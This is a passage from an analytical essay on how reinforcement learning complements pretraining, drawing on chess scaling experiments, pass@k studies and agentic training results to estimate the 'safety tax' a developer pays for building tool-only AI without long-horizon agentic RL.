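The researchers pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess, using a vocabulary of 81 tokens. Supervised fine-tuning then taught the models to write out several possible continuations of a game before choosing one, so they reason in chess moves, not words. In the RL stage, the models solved puzzles that each have one correct line of play. The model makes a move, receives the opponent's reply and moves again. It earns a reward of 1 if every move is right and 0 otherwise. The runs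 covered 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, using models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters.

Within the range they tested, the share *S* of puzzles that a model solves at the first attempt followed a simple law:

$$S=f(L)+g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C_{\mathrm{RL}}}{10^{20}}.$$

Here *L* is the pretraining loss, *N* the number of parameters, *T* the number of pretraining tokens and *C*<sub>RL</sub> the compute used for RL. The first term is the score after 10<sup>20</sup> operations of RL. The function *g* is the slope, meaning the gain in score from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

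Pretraining affects both terms. Models with a lower loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and the ordering was nearly perfect at 10<sup>20</sup> operations (a rank correlation of 0.99). The slope, which is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL, also rose with the logarithm of pretraining tokens (a correlation of 0.84), which is direct evidence that pretraining and RL are complements. When Shen and colleagues refitted the law with one model size left out at a time, ten times more pretraining tokens added between 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points to the slope. Model size had a weaker effect.

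The law predicted individual held-out runs to within about 2 percentage points, but it was off by about 5 points when all runs of the largest model were held out. The slope was harder to predict than the level, so the evidence that better pretraining raises the final score is stronger than the evidence that it speeds up learning.

For the 20-million-parameter model, they could also run RL long enough to estimate where it would stop helping. The estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% of puzzles solved, and checkpoints with lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings. A weakly pretrained model therefore can't always catch up by doing more RL.

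### The best share for RL

Shen and colleagues also looked for the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. For the 20-million-parameter model, the runs with the best first-attempt scores used 5% of the compute for RL when the budget was small and 32% when it was large. With a small budget, a model that started RL early was too weak to benefit from it, so more pretraining helped more. As the budget grew, extra pretraining helped less and less.

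If those shares are close to optimal, the condition *R*/*P* = *c*/*b* implies that the value of a tenfold increase in RL, relative to one in pretraining, rose about ninefold as the shares changed. Part of this rise comes from complementarity and part from diminishing returns to pretraining. Under the fitted law, the best share for RL was about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million. Splits some way from these do almost as well, so the exact percentages mean little, but the range of good splits moves toward RL as compute grows.

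Each of these attempts could run to about 3,000 tokens and provided at most one bit of information. The information argument therefore implies that RL uses compute very inefficiently, but RL received up to a third of the budget in the best plan.

The fitted curves also allow a crude estimate, which Shen and colleagues did not calculate, of how much more pretraining a chess model would need to make up for a lack of RL. On puzzles of intermediate difficulty, a model with a pretraining loss of 0.50 solves about 10% after fine-tuning and about 24% after a further 10<sup>20</sup> operations of RL. Their pretraining fit implies that no amount of compute can bring the loss below 0.412, and even at that loss a model without RL would solve only about 25%. A developer without RL would thus need almost unlimited pretraining to match this middling model with RL, and could never match one that solves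 more than about 25%.

That result extrapolates the curves far beyond the data. The comparison is also unfair to the restrained developer, because the fine-tuning recipe taught models to explore several continuations, and a simpler recipe gave better first-attempt scores.

The results were different when the model got 16 tries (pass@16). The smallest of the four models improved with RL, quickly at first and then gradually. The larger models' scores stayed nearly flat, and a few declined slightly. Additional pretraining often raised pass@16 more than spending the same compute on RL. In these experiments, a developer who could sample 16 answers and reliably pick out a correct one would lose little by skipping RL, but would lose a lot if customers needed the first answer to be right.

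### What RL did to the choice of moves

Chess also lets researchers list every legal move and calculate how likely the model is to choose each one. Shen and colleagues did this for a 50-million-parameter model before and after RL, averaging over 128 samples of its reasoning for each puzzle.

The simplest possibility is that RL makes the model more confident in whatever it already preferred. This would mean raising every move's probability to the same power, then rescaling them to sum to 1. The best fit of this kind accounted for only about 17% of the difference between the two versions of the model after 750 training steps, so most of the change was less uniform.

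On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard ones, it also lifted into the top three some correct moves that the fine-tuned model had given a probability below 5%. In one such puzzle, the pretrained model put about 95% of its probability on a wrong move. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, and RL gradually made the correct one the most likely. Whether RL uncovers hidden abilities or creates new ones in such cases is part of a wider dispute, but few users would have found the correct move by asking the model once before RL.

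On harder puzzles, RL also often reinforced a wrong move that the model already favored, while the correct move stayed out of the top three. This helps explain the flat pass@16 curves. When a model puts nearly all its probability on a wrong move, it repeats that move in all 16 attempts, and these failures offset some of the gains on other puzzles.

After RL, the models considered more alternatives and proposed better moves, but they explored lines of about the same length as before and still struggled with continuations of more than five moves. This is a little discouraging for anyone who hopes to learn about long-horizon agents from chess puzzles, because planning far ahead is the skill that agentic RL most needs to teach.

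### Does the pattern hold outside chess?

Shen and colleagues ran one check with a language model. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on mostly mathematical text and saved 14 versions between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They fine-tuned each version in the same way, then trained it with RL on about 25,000 mathematics problems. Versions with longer pretraining again scored higher for the same RL compute, and their scores rose more steeply during RL. Because the check used only one model size, it doesn't show whether size affects the result.

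Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested this independently in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They applied RL to a 1-billion-parameter language model at various points in its pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised the model's score on grade-school mathematics from about 2% to about 18%, although some runs that started this early did not improve. RL raised scores much less on competition problems, so they tried two remedies. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the pretraining made the gain from RL substantially larger. Training a model four times the size raised scores both before and after RL, but the gain stayed about the same.

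So relevant data mattered more than model size, which fits the larger effect of tokens in the chess law. But *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that larger models consistently learned more efficiently from RL on mathematics, over a range from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The comparison between 1 and 4 billion parameters may have been too narrow to show this effect.

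Tool-only developers can improve their models with better-chosen text, which is the obvious way to make up for missing RL. But the finding about data implies that the same text would help a rival that uses RL even more, because the rival would get the improvement in its base model plus a bigger gain from RL afterward.

Bansal and colleagues also found that RL raised pass@32 when applied directly to a base model, but lowered it when supervised fine-tuning came first. Shen and colleagues always fine-tuned before RL. The flat pass@16 curves in chess may therefore partly reflect that fine-tuning, and RL without it could be harder to replace with sampling.

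There is also evidence against complementarity. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that RL adds only modest gains once pretraining has covered a substantial fraction of the moderately hard problems. RL helped most when the base model had seen a few of them, raising pass@128 by more than 22 points on problems considerably harder than those in the pretraining data.

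The chess results show a similar pattern. On the easiest puzzles, the better-pretrained models soon solved nearly all of them, and their measured slopes were small. The two findings fit together if the value of RL on a given task first rises and then falls as the base model improves, with complementarity holding only during the rise. A model that can't do the task at all earns no reward to learn from, and a model that has mastered it has nothing left to gain.

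### How the tax could grow

Suppose that RL adds 5 points per tenfold increase and that a developer has gone through four of them, for 20 points in all. Passive training adds 10 points per tenfold increase, so replacing the RL takes 100 times the passive compute. For the next generation of models, the developer spends ten times as much on both. Even if the slope stays at 5, RL now adds 25 points and replacing it takes about 300 times the passive compute. If the better base model raises the slope to 6, RL adds 30 points and replacing it takes 1,000 times. RL is no cheaper than before, since each tenfold increase still costs ten times as much as the last. (These numbers are also invented.)

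Such growth needs RL to keep producing gains over many tenfold increases. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the RL for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 to give steady gains per tenfold increase over many thousands of steps, so the pattern is at least a practical target for models much larger than the chess ones. The pattern can't continue forever, because scores on any particular test level off. Still, developers have been adding more after pretraining. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that open reasoning models gained 6.9 index points a year with the base model's pretraining loss held constant, though this includes gains from the kinds of training that a tool-only developer may use.

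The complementarity experiments differ greatly from the training of frontier agents. The largest chess model in the RL sweeps had 680 million parameters. The test puzzles took at most 12 moves, each had a single correct solution, and the computer could check every move exactly. Shen and colleagues also counted operations, not elapsed time, so their best shares don't account for the waiting and idle machines that make agentic RL expensive. The mathematics experiments didn't involve long-horizon action either.

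A simple calculation suggests that complementarity could be stronger for long tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps, the model must get every one right, and mistakes are independent. A model that succeeds at 90% of steps completes the task 0.5% of the time, so almost no attempt earns a reward. At 99% per step it completes 60% of its attempts, which is close to the rate at which a pass-or-fail reward is most informative. A modest improvement in the base model therefore makes a nearly useless training task an excellent one. At 99.9% per step the model completes 95% of its attempts, and more RL on that task would improve it little. But the developer can move on to tasks of 500 steps, where the same model succeeds about 61% of the time.

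## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring out existing ones?

How well extra sampling can replace RL depends on whether RL adds abilities or mostly elicits existing ones.

The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks that most of a model's intelligence comes from passive training. In a reply to Gwern's essay on tool AI, he accepted that agents are useful and that people will build them, but he thought prediction on static data would be hard to beat as a way of turning computation into intelligence. He called the pretrained model behind GPT-3.5 an "intelligence forklift" that had taken 99.9% of the compute, and described the rest of the training as a light adapter that made it a useful chatbot. That proportion is out of date, since xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggested equal amounts of RL and pretraining, but Barak could still be right about where the intelligence comes from.

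Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that RL can teach language models new skills. They note that the most famous precedent is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go from scratch through RL until it could beat human experts. But Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that there are far fewer possible moves in Go than possible continuations of a text. A language model that started RL from scratch would almost never receive a reward. Developers therefore start from a pretrained model, whose attempts are mostly sensible, but this also keeps RL's exploration close to what the model would have written anyway.

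### Success within many attempts

Average accuracy can't settle the matter, because it rises both when a model learns to solve new problems and when it solves familiar ones more often. Researchers therefore turned to pass@k with a large *k*. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

A base model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has about an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts (its pass@100). Suppose RL raises the success rate per attempt to 40%. The gap in pass@k between the base model and the RL-trained model is then 38 points at one attempt, 13 points at 100 and almost zero at 400, so RL has only made success more frequent. If the base model's success rate had been zero, its pass@k would have stayed at zero, and the gap would have grown with every extra attempt.

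Yue and colleagues ran this test on mathematics, programming and problems with images. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion against versions that other researchers had trained further with RL that rewarded only correct answers. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The results were similar in programming and on images, although the starting models there had already been fine-tuned.

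They also trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tracked its score on those problems:

| RL steps | Solved at the first attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

On similar problems that they had kept out of training, first-attempt accuracy rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%.

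*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that RL can raise pass@1 but lower pass@k by pushing a model's success rates on different problems toward the extremes. For example, if a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, its pass@1 is 10%, and with 100 attempts it almost certainly solves both. If RL raises one success rate to 90% and lowers the other to zero, pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@k can never exceed 50%.

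The detailed results also suggest that RL brings out existing abilities. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The RL-trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. On two problems Yue and colleagues examined closely, the base model also gave a high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions. Making the RL-trained model's output more random improved its pass@k slightly but didn't close the gap with the base model. Six RL algorithms gave similar results.

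Imitation did better. A model that had learned from solutions by DeepSeek R1 stayed well above its base model at every number of attempts.

### Lucky guesses and unlimited attempts

Yue and colleagues gave their models up to 1,024 attempts at each AIME problem, which is enough to get many answers right by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve 23% of the problems within 256 attempts and 64% within 1,024. Those scores are therefore hard to interpret without further checks.

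The researchers checked in several ways whether the models were guessing correctly by luck. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to grade-school problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had valid reasoning at least once for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On equally hard AIME problems, the base model had valid reasoning for five of six (they left out one unclear case) and the RL-trained model for four of six. They also removed the AIME problems that a model could sometimes answer without showing any reasoning, and the curves for the remaining 18 looked much the same. Programming is the best check, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. The samples they read were small, but guessing doesn't seem to explain the main result.

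A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would solve every problem, and RL could never add an ability. Any claim that a base model "can" solve a problem therefore assumes a limit on the number of attempts. Yue and colleagues accept this and reply that their limits of 128 to 1,024 attempts are practical. That many attempts is reasonable for a competition problem, but much less so for a task that takes an agent a day.

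### Learning to combine skills

Yuan and colleagues suspect that the usual benchmarks hide what RL can teach. If a base model already solves most problems within a few hundred attempts, RL is unlikely to teach it anything else. So they built a task that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data.

The task uses 25 functions that change a string of letters, each with a meaningless name such as func_16. One removes repeated letters, so "tihess" becomes "tihes", and another reverses the string. Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters until it had learned what each function did. They then hid the definitions and used RL on problems that applied two functions in a row, rewarding only the correct final string. They tested the model on functions not used during RL.

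After RL on problems with at most two functions, accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on three-function problems and from 1% to 15% on four-function problems. RL on single functions left accuracy on problems with three or more functions near zero. When the model was instead fine-tuned on its own correct solutions to the two-function problems, its accuracy on three-function problems never passed 2.6%.

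The pass@k gap between the models with and without RL shrank with more attempts on one- and two-function problems, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On the harder five-function problems, it grew instead, from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024.

Before this RL, more than half of the model's failures on three-function problems came from ignoring the combination, for example by working through only one function. After it, those failures disappeared, and most of the remaining errors were mistakes in applying a single function. The new skill also carried over to Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Without any RL on Countdown, accuracy on three-number problems rose from about 17% to 35%, but only in a model that had already learned the basics of the game through fine-tuning. This may partly support Barak's view, since RL added the skill of combining,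 while the individual skills came from training on fixed data.

Other experiments disagree about how much RL can do. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that RL on separate mathematical skills made models good at each skill but seldom able to combine them, and accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy mostly stayed near zero. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this training never rewarded combination, which fits their own failure with single functions. Their explanation has more trouble with *Select and Improve* (2026), where RL extended two-part problems to chains of three to five parts only if the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model had the separate skills. By contrast, *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* used a small artificial language in which the researchers knew everything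 the model had seen in pretraining, and found that RL solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. RL can evidently extend a weak tendency to combine skills, but it is less clear that it can create one.

### Better steps, new solutions

Wang and colleagues found that models trained with RL only on single steps could then solve some problems that required several. They created four symbolic systems, including a simplified Enigma machine and a Rubik's cube, and trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on one operation at a time. The test problems combined two to five operations in sequence. Before RL, a model had failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. After RL, it solved 22.6% of them at least an eighth of the time, with an average success rate of about 60% on that 22.6%.

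They explain this by multiplying the success rates of the individual steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes five steps in a row 0.24% of the time. If RL raises each step to 70%, the model completes all five 17% of the time. Measured success rates on whole problems correlated with the product of the success rates on their steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

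This seems to conflict with Yuan and colleagues' finding that training on single functions taught their model almost nothing about long problems. A likely reason is that their model ignored part of the problem, so getting better at individual steps couldn't help. The models in the symbolic systems could probably already follow a chain of steps but made mistakes along the way.

Wang and colleagues count the newly solved problems as a new capability because they define a model that fails every time under heavy sampling as lacking the capability. But a model that solves a problem 0.24% of the time has about a 27% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, and a 95% chance in 1,230. By the standard of Yue and colleagues, the model could already produce at least some of these solutions before RL. The two groups may disagree less about what RL does than about how many failures show that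 a model can't do something. A tool-only developer can set aside the definition and compare what it would spend on 1,230 attempts per problem with what it would spend on a model that needs only a handful.

In these experiments, RL also made Llama and Gemma noticeably worse at some single operations that they had mastered earlier, while Qwen mostly avoided this. RL maximizes the average reward, so it can sacrifice a skill that few training problems require.

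### Problems that the model never solves

RL has trouble with the hardest problems because it learns only from differences between attempts. With *G* attempts at a problem, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G.$$

If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, about 15% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures. At a success rate of 0.01%, one group in 1,250 does.

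Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this. They had their model attempt every training problem 256 times to find the ones it rarely or never solved. A teacher model wrote worked solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, and they fine-tuned their model on the solutions. They then ran RL on problems of suitable difficulty. After three rounds, pass@256 averaged 9.8 points higher than before training across five models and three mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

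They also counted the cases in which a model failed a test problem in all 256 attempts. There were 538 such cases before training, and the trained models solved 226 of them. The total fell only to 350, however, because in 38 other cases a model now failed every attempt at a problem it had solved before training.

The gain can't all be attributed to RL, because the new method included a teacher and the ordinary RL did not. Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model raises the whole pass@k curve, and a few dozen solutions could supply the missing ideas. The ordinary RL also looks weak. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's first-attempt score on MATH500 from 17.7% to 24.0%, whereas Yue and colleagues raised the same base model's score on the same benchmark from 34.5% to 74.4%. Still, the comparison with the models before training holds, and it shows that very little outside help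 can move the limit. A tool-only developer could use this method, which would reduce the safety tax.

### Small errors over long tasks

Suppose, as in the earlier 50-step example, that a single mistake fails the task. An agent that gets each of *n* steps right with probability *q* then completes the task with probability *q<sup>n</sup>*. Over 100 steps, raising *q* from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the success rate from about 0.6% to 37%.

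Few people would call the improvement from 95% to 99% a new ability. The agent could already do every step, and RL has only made it more dependable. But the attempts needed to make up for that small difference increase rapidly with the length of the task:

| Steps in the task | Success at 95% per step | Success at 99% per step | Attempts the 95% model needs to match one by the 99% model |
|---|---|---|---|
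| 10 | 60% | 90% | 3 |
| 50 | 7.7% | 61% | 12 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 77 |
| 200 | 0.004% | 13% | 4,100 |

Even if agentic RL only elicited existing abilities, it could determine which developers can do long tasks at all. To complete a 200-step task, a developer without agentic RL would have to pay for 4,100 attempts, while a rival with it succeeds about one time in seven.

The model does much better if somebody can check each step. Two independent tries at a step, with a reliable way to recognize the right one, raise the success rate per step from 95% to 99.75%. The model then completes 100 steps 78% of the time, more often than the 99% model does, and needs at most two attempts per step. This could be realistic for tool-only AI, since people carry out the actions and can catch some of the errors before they do harm. It works less well if the model tends to make the same mistake twice.

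### When nobody can check the result

Pass@k counts a success even if nobody could tell which attempt was right. Yue and colleagues say they use it to find a model's limits, not to measure how useful the model is in practice.

There is a 37% chance that at least one of the 77 attempts at a 100-step task succeeded. But if the user can't tell good results from bad, a random pick is right only 0.6% of the time, the same as a single attempt. For programs, the user can run tests to find one that works. For a mathematics problem, the user can take the most common answer, which works if the wrong answers are scattered. Neither method helps much with a business plan or a historical analysis, where all 77 results will differ and several will look convincing. A user also can't make 77 attempts at a negotiation.

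RL also needs a way to decide which attempts deserve a reward, but only during training. A developer can train a model on tasks with tests and then sell it for tasks without them. If the reliability carries over, customers get it on the first attempt, which a rival who depends on sampling can't offer. The chess experiments also suggest this advantage, since RL made some correct moves likely that the model had previously given a probability below 5%.

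### From reasoning to agents

Nearly all of this evidence concerns reasoning RL, which a tool-only developer can also use. Long-horizon agentic RL may add more abilities, and Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that multi-turn interaction might take a model beyond its earlier limits.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested this with a search tool in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026). Some questions, such as the nationality of a certain film's director, need one search to find the director's name and a second to look the person up. A model limited to one search can't answer them reliably, however many times it tries. A person could also solve this problem by running the searches for the model, without any agentic RL. The researchers used RL to train a fine-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 200 questions, allowing up to five searches for each.

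On 100 such two-stage questions, the RL-trained model solved 81 within 64 attempts and the original solved 77. With a single attempt, the original was slightly ahead, 36% to 34%, so the RL-trained model took the lead only with more attempts, the opposite of the pattern in mathematics. But the two models differed on only six questions, five that only the RL-trained model solved and one that only the original did. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. On mathematics without tools, which the training did not include, each model solved three problems that the other missed.

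Imitation did worse than RL in this test. Fine-tuning on 200 expert trajectories for the same questions reduced the number solved to 73 and cut the variety of searches the model tried by almost two thirds. RL solved nine questions that imitation missed, while imitation solved only one that RL missed, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance. This is discouraging for a tool-only developer who hopes to copy agents' trajectories, though 200 is a small number and Kimi-Dev did well with about 5,000.

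*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more consistent advantage, with models trained with agentic RL staying ahead of the originals as the number of attempts grew in programming, tool use, database queries and a grid puzzle called FrozenLake. Yet the trained models' individual actions were no better. When Zhu and colleagues put a 4-billion-parameter model in the same situations before and after RL, the trained version chose the better action only 46.8% of the time in programming and 42.8% in FrozenLake.

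The trained version recovered from mistakes better than the original. When Zhu and colleagues inserted a wrong action, the trained version made the better next move about two thirds of the time in both tasks. It then finished 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the original, and 51.3% of the puzzles, compared with 38.6%.

So the simple formula *q<sup>n</sup>* describes these agents badly, because it treats every mistake as fatal. If an agent recovers from a share *r* of its mistakes, the chance of getting safely past each step is

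$$1-(1-q)(1-r).$$

With *q* at 0.95, an agent that recovers from four in five mistakes gets past 99% of steps. Its success rate over 100 steps rises from 0.6% to 37%, the same jump as before, even though its first choice of action is no better. Reasoning RL may not teach this kind of recovery very well, because the model gets no responses from an environment while it works. But the model can still practice combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks improves single skills more than training on single skills improves performance on combined tasks.

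The agent experiments used small models, and the search tasks took at most five rounds, so they are weak evidence about training runs with hundreds of steps. The arithmetic suggests that sampling becomes a worse substitute for RL as tasks get longer, so the pass@k results from mathematics probably understate what a tool-only developer would lose on long tasks. But recovery takes extra turns, and when Zhu and colleagues allowed only a few, the advantage of RL shrank and the original model did better on some tasks. If a person has to carry out every action, there may be few turns to spare, which would reduce the advantage of agentic RL.

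## If agentic training is mostly elicitation, is restraint cheap or pointless?

If a base model already has most of an agent's abilities, a tool-only developer can bring them out with little extra training, but so can anyone else who gets hold of the tool. Evidence that the developer loses little by skipping agentic training is therefore also a reason to doubt that skipping it achieves much.

Let *C* be the cost of the cheapest way, short of agentic RL, to turn a given tool into an agent of a given ability. The safety tax is at most *C*, because a developer who wants that ability without agentic RL can get it for that amount. The protection is also at most *C*, because an outsider with the same access to the model can do the same. If *C* is a few hundred dollars, restraint costs the developer almost nothing, but it also does almost nothing to stop an outsider from building the agent.

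This symmetry could fail in two ways. *C* may be low only because other developers have already trained agents that can be copied. And restraint may protect against something other than ability, since two models with the same abilities can differ in what they try to do.

### Base models at work

Agent benchmarks are designed for models that follow instructions and call tools in a fixed format, but a base model only continues text. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore present the working session as a log for the base model to continue. The model writes the next entry's thought and command, a program runs the command and adds the computer's output to the log, and the model continues from there.

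The first three entries come from a session by an instruction-tuned model and show the base model the pattern. Qin and colleagues checked that these entries didn't reveal the solution. Their program also gives the base model one hint if it submits its work without having edited anything, and another if it keeps repeating a command. The base model's weights stay as they were after pretraining.

On SWE-bench Verified, six open base models fixed between 7% and 38% of the bugs at the first attempt when they worked through SWE-agent, a program that connects a model to a code repository. With a similar program, OpenHands, the range was 4% to 39%. Qin and colleagues then compared two of the strongest base models with their finished versions, which had gone through fine-tuning and other later training:

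| | Qwen3.5-35B, base | Qwen3.5-35B, finished | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the first attempt | 34.2% | 49.4% | 37.7% | 74.0% |
| Revised the code after a failed test | 31.8% | 63.8% | 28.3% | 57.3% |
| Formally submitted a solution | 20.6% | 52.2% | 26.8% | 89.0% |

The base models reached 69% and 51% of the finished models' scores. Much of the shortfall came from attempts that weren't completed. MiMo's base version ended 35% of its attempts with an empty patch, compared with under 2% for the finished version. That fits elicitation, since a model that can write a patch but often doesn't has a reliability problem. But sampling more attempts doesn't always make up the difference. Within eight attempts, Qwen's base version fixed 56% of the bugs, more than its finished version fixed in one. MiMo's base version fixed 59%, well short of its finished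 version's 74%.

These gaps are a poor estimate of what agentic RL contributes. The finished models ran without the starting entries and hints, and their later training included methods that a tool-only developer may use.

The results also depended heavily on the log's format. On a sample of 100 bugs, the same Qwen base model fixed 4% when Qin and colleagues wrote the log in JSON, a rigid data format, and 33% when they used ordinary text with tags around the commands. A low score from a base model is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the ability, since a different prompt might raise the score.

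### Agents' records in the pretraining text

Many developers now include trajectories, which are records of agents at work, in pretraining data, so base models may not have picked up these abilities from human-written text alone.

Qin and colleagues saw the effect in their own 30-billion-parameter model, which they tested at nine points during pretraining. After two stages without any trajectories, it fixed 10.2% of the bugs. The third stage added trajectory-like data, and the score rose to 27.3%. Two more stages brought it to 30.7%. Before the third stage, 97% of the model's tool calls were already valid, so it could issue commands. Its use of them improved, and the share of attempts that ended in a usable patch rose from 36% to 64%. The third stage also lengthened the training context from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, which may explain part of the gain.

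Yandex's Alice AI Team (2026) ran into the same problem in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*. The team ended its base model's training with long solutions to hard problems, at first without any tool use. It then fine-tuned this model and a Qwen base model in the same way to act as agents, and its own model did substantially worse than Qwen on most agentic benchmarks despite its strong reasoning. Adding tool-use trajectories to pretraining closed much of the gap, and the new model matched or beat Qwen on some tasks. It also learned more steadily in later RL and reached a higher level.

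Two of the team's collections, one of database tasks and one of searches, came to only about 8 billion tokens, or less than 0.05% of the 17.5 trillion in general pretraining. Adding the whole final stage, which combined reasoning and agentic data, raised the score on SWE-bench Verified after identical fine-tuning from 31.0% to 54.2%.

Kimi-Dev seems to point the other way, because it became a capable agent after training that Yang and colleagues describe as non-agentic. To test how well each training stage had prepared the model, they fine-tuned four versions on varying numbers of trajectories. The raw base model needed about 400 million tokens, or 5,016 trajectories, to reach its best score. The version with reasoning RL matched that score with only 8 million tokens, or roughly 100 trajectories. In long sessions, the raw model made little further progress after about 50 turns, while the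 version with reasoning RL was still improving after 70.

The two results are easier to reconcile if we look at each training stage separately. The version of Kimi-Dev that had only the extra passive training, with no reasoning RL, performed about as well as the others once it had 200 trajectories to learn from. Its passive training included synthetic records of agents and a lot of material on the task it was tested on. The Alice AI Team's reasoning data came from mathematics and competitive programming, which are much further from an agent's work. So reasoning practice can prepare a model for agentic work in the same field, but passive training on the right records seems to provide most of the preparation.

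This points to a smaller tax, since a tool-only developer does passive training anyway. But keeping agents' records out of the data would raise the tax considerably, because Qin and colleagues' model had reached only about a third of its final score before it was trained on trajectories.

### Learning from an expert's choices

A known weakness of plain imitation is that it trains the model to reproduce what an expert did without showing it which of its own likely choices are wrong. RL does show this, but it requires running whole sessions. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) gets some of the same information without running any.

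They go through an expert's trajectory step by step. At each step, the model being trained proposes four possible next actions. The method discards any that amount to the expert's choice and takes the one that the model considers most likely from the rest. That is a mistake the model would plausibly make in this situation. Training then raises the probability of the expert's action *a*<sup>+</sup> relative to the mistake *a*<sup>−</sup>, by minimizing

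$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}\right]\right).$$

Here *s* is the situation, π<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training, π<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy from before this stage, σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the model favors the expert's action more than the frozen copy does. An ordinary imitation term keeps the expert's action from becoming less likely in absolute terms. Nothing runs in the environment, and no reward depends on how the task ends, so a tool-only developer could use this method without breaking the rule against long-horizon agentic RL.

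Chen and Yuille compared it with fine-tuning and with online RL on the retail part of τ-bench, where an agent uses a shop's systems to help a simulated customer:

| Model size | Fine-tuning | Agentic-DPO | Online RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 18.0% | 35.2% | 32.1% |
| 4 billion | 20.4% | 38.5% | 35.4% |
| 9 billion | 21.7% | 41.4% | 40.0% |

With the largest model, a training step took 1.6 times as long with Agentic-DPO as with fine-tuning, and 13.6 times as long with online RL. The results of the two better methods, Agentic-DPO and RL, were within each other's margin of error at that size, so Agentic-DPO matched RL in less than an eighth of the time per step.

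This is the best evidence that the tax can be small, but RL had a modest budget here. On another benchmark, RL used only four attempts per task, and often all four had the same result, which left nothing to learn from. Chen and Yuille also note that their method can only teach choices in situations the expert encountered, so it doesn't teach the model what to do when an unusual mistake leads somewhere the expert never went.

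Earlier experiments suggested that recovery from mistakes is much of what agentic RL teaches, so this limit matters. Two methods partly address it. Chen and Yuille insert wrong actions into some of the expert's sessions and train the model on the correct next step. *Nanbeige 4.2-3B* (Nanbeige LLM Lab, 2026) describes training a small model from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin on trajectories that keep an agent's real errors. Each error and its consequences stay in the model's context, but the model trains only on the good turns, including those that correct the error. Both methods cover only mistakes that someone has already recorded or thought of.

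### What RL still added

*REDSearcher* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran the stages one after another on a search agent with 30 billion parameters, so we can see what each contributed. It measured the average score on four benchmarks of hard questions, most of which require many searches.

The model scored 42.8 with fine-tuning on trajectories alone. Training it before the fine-tuning, first on extracting facts and planning and then on simulated tool use and long searches, raised the score to 47.4. Agentic RL then raised it to 51.3 and cut the average number of tool calls from 100.6 to 90.1.

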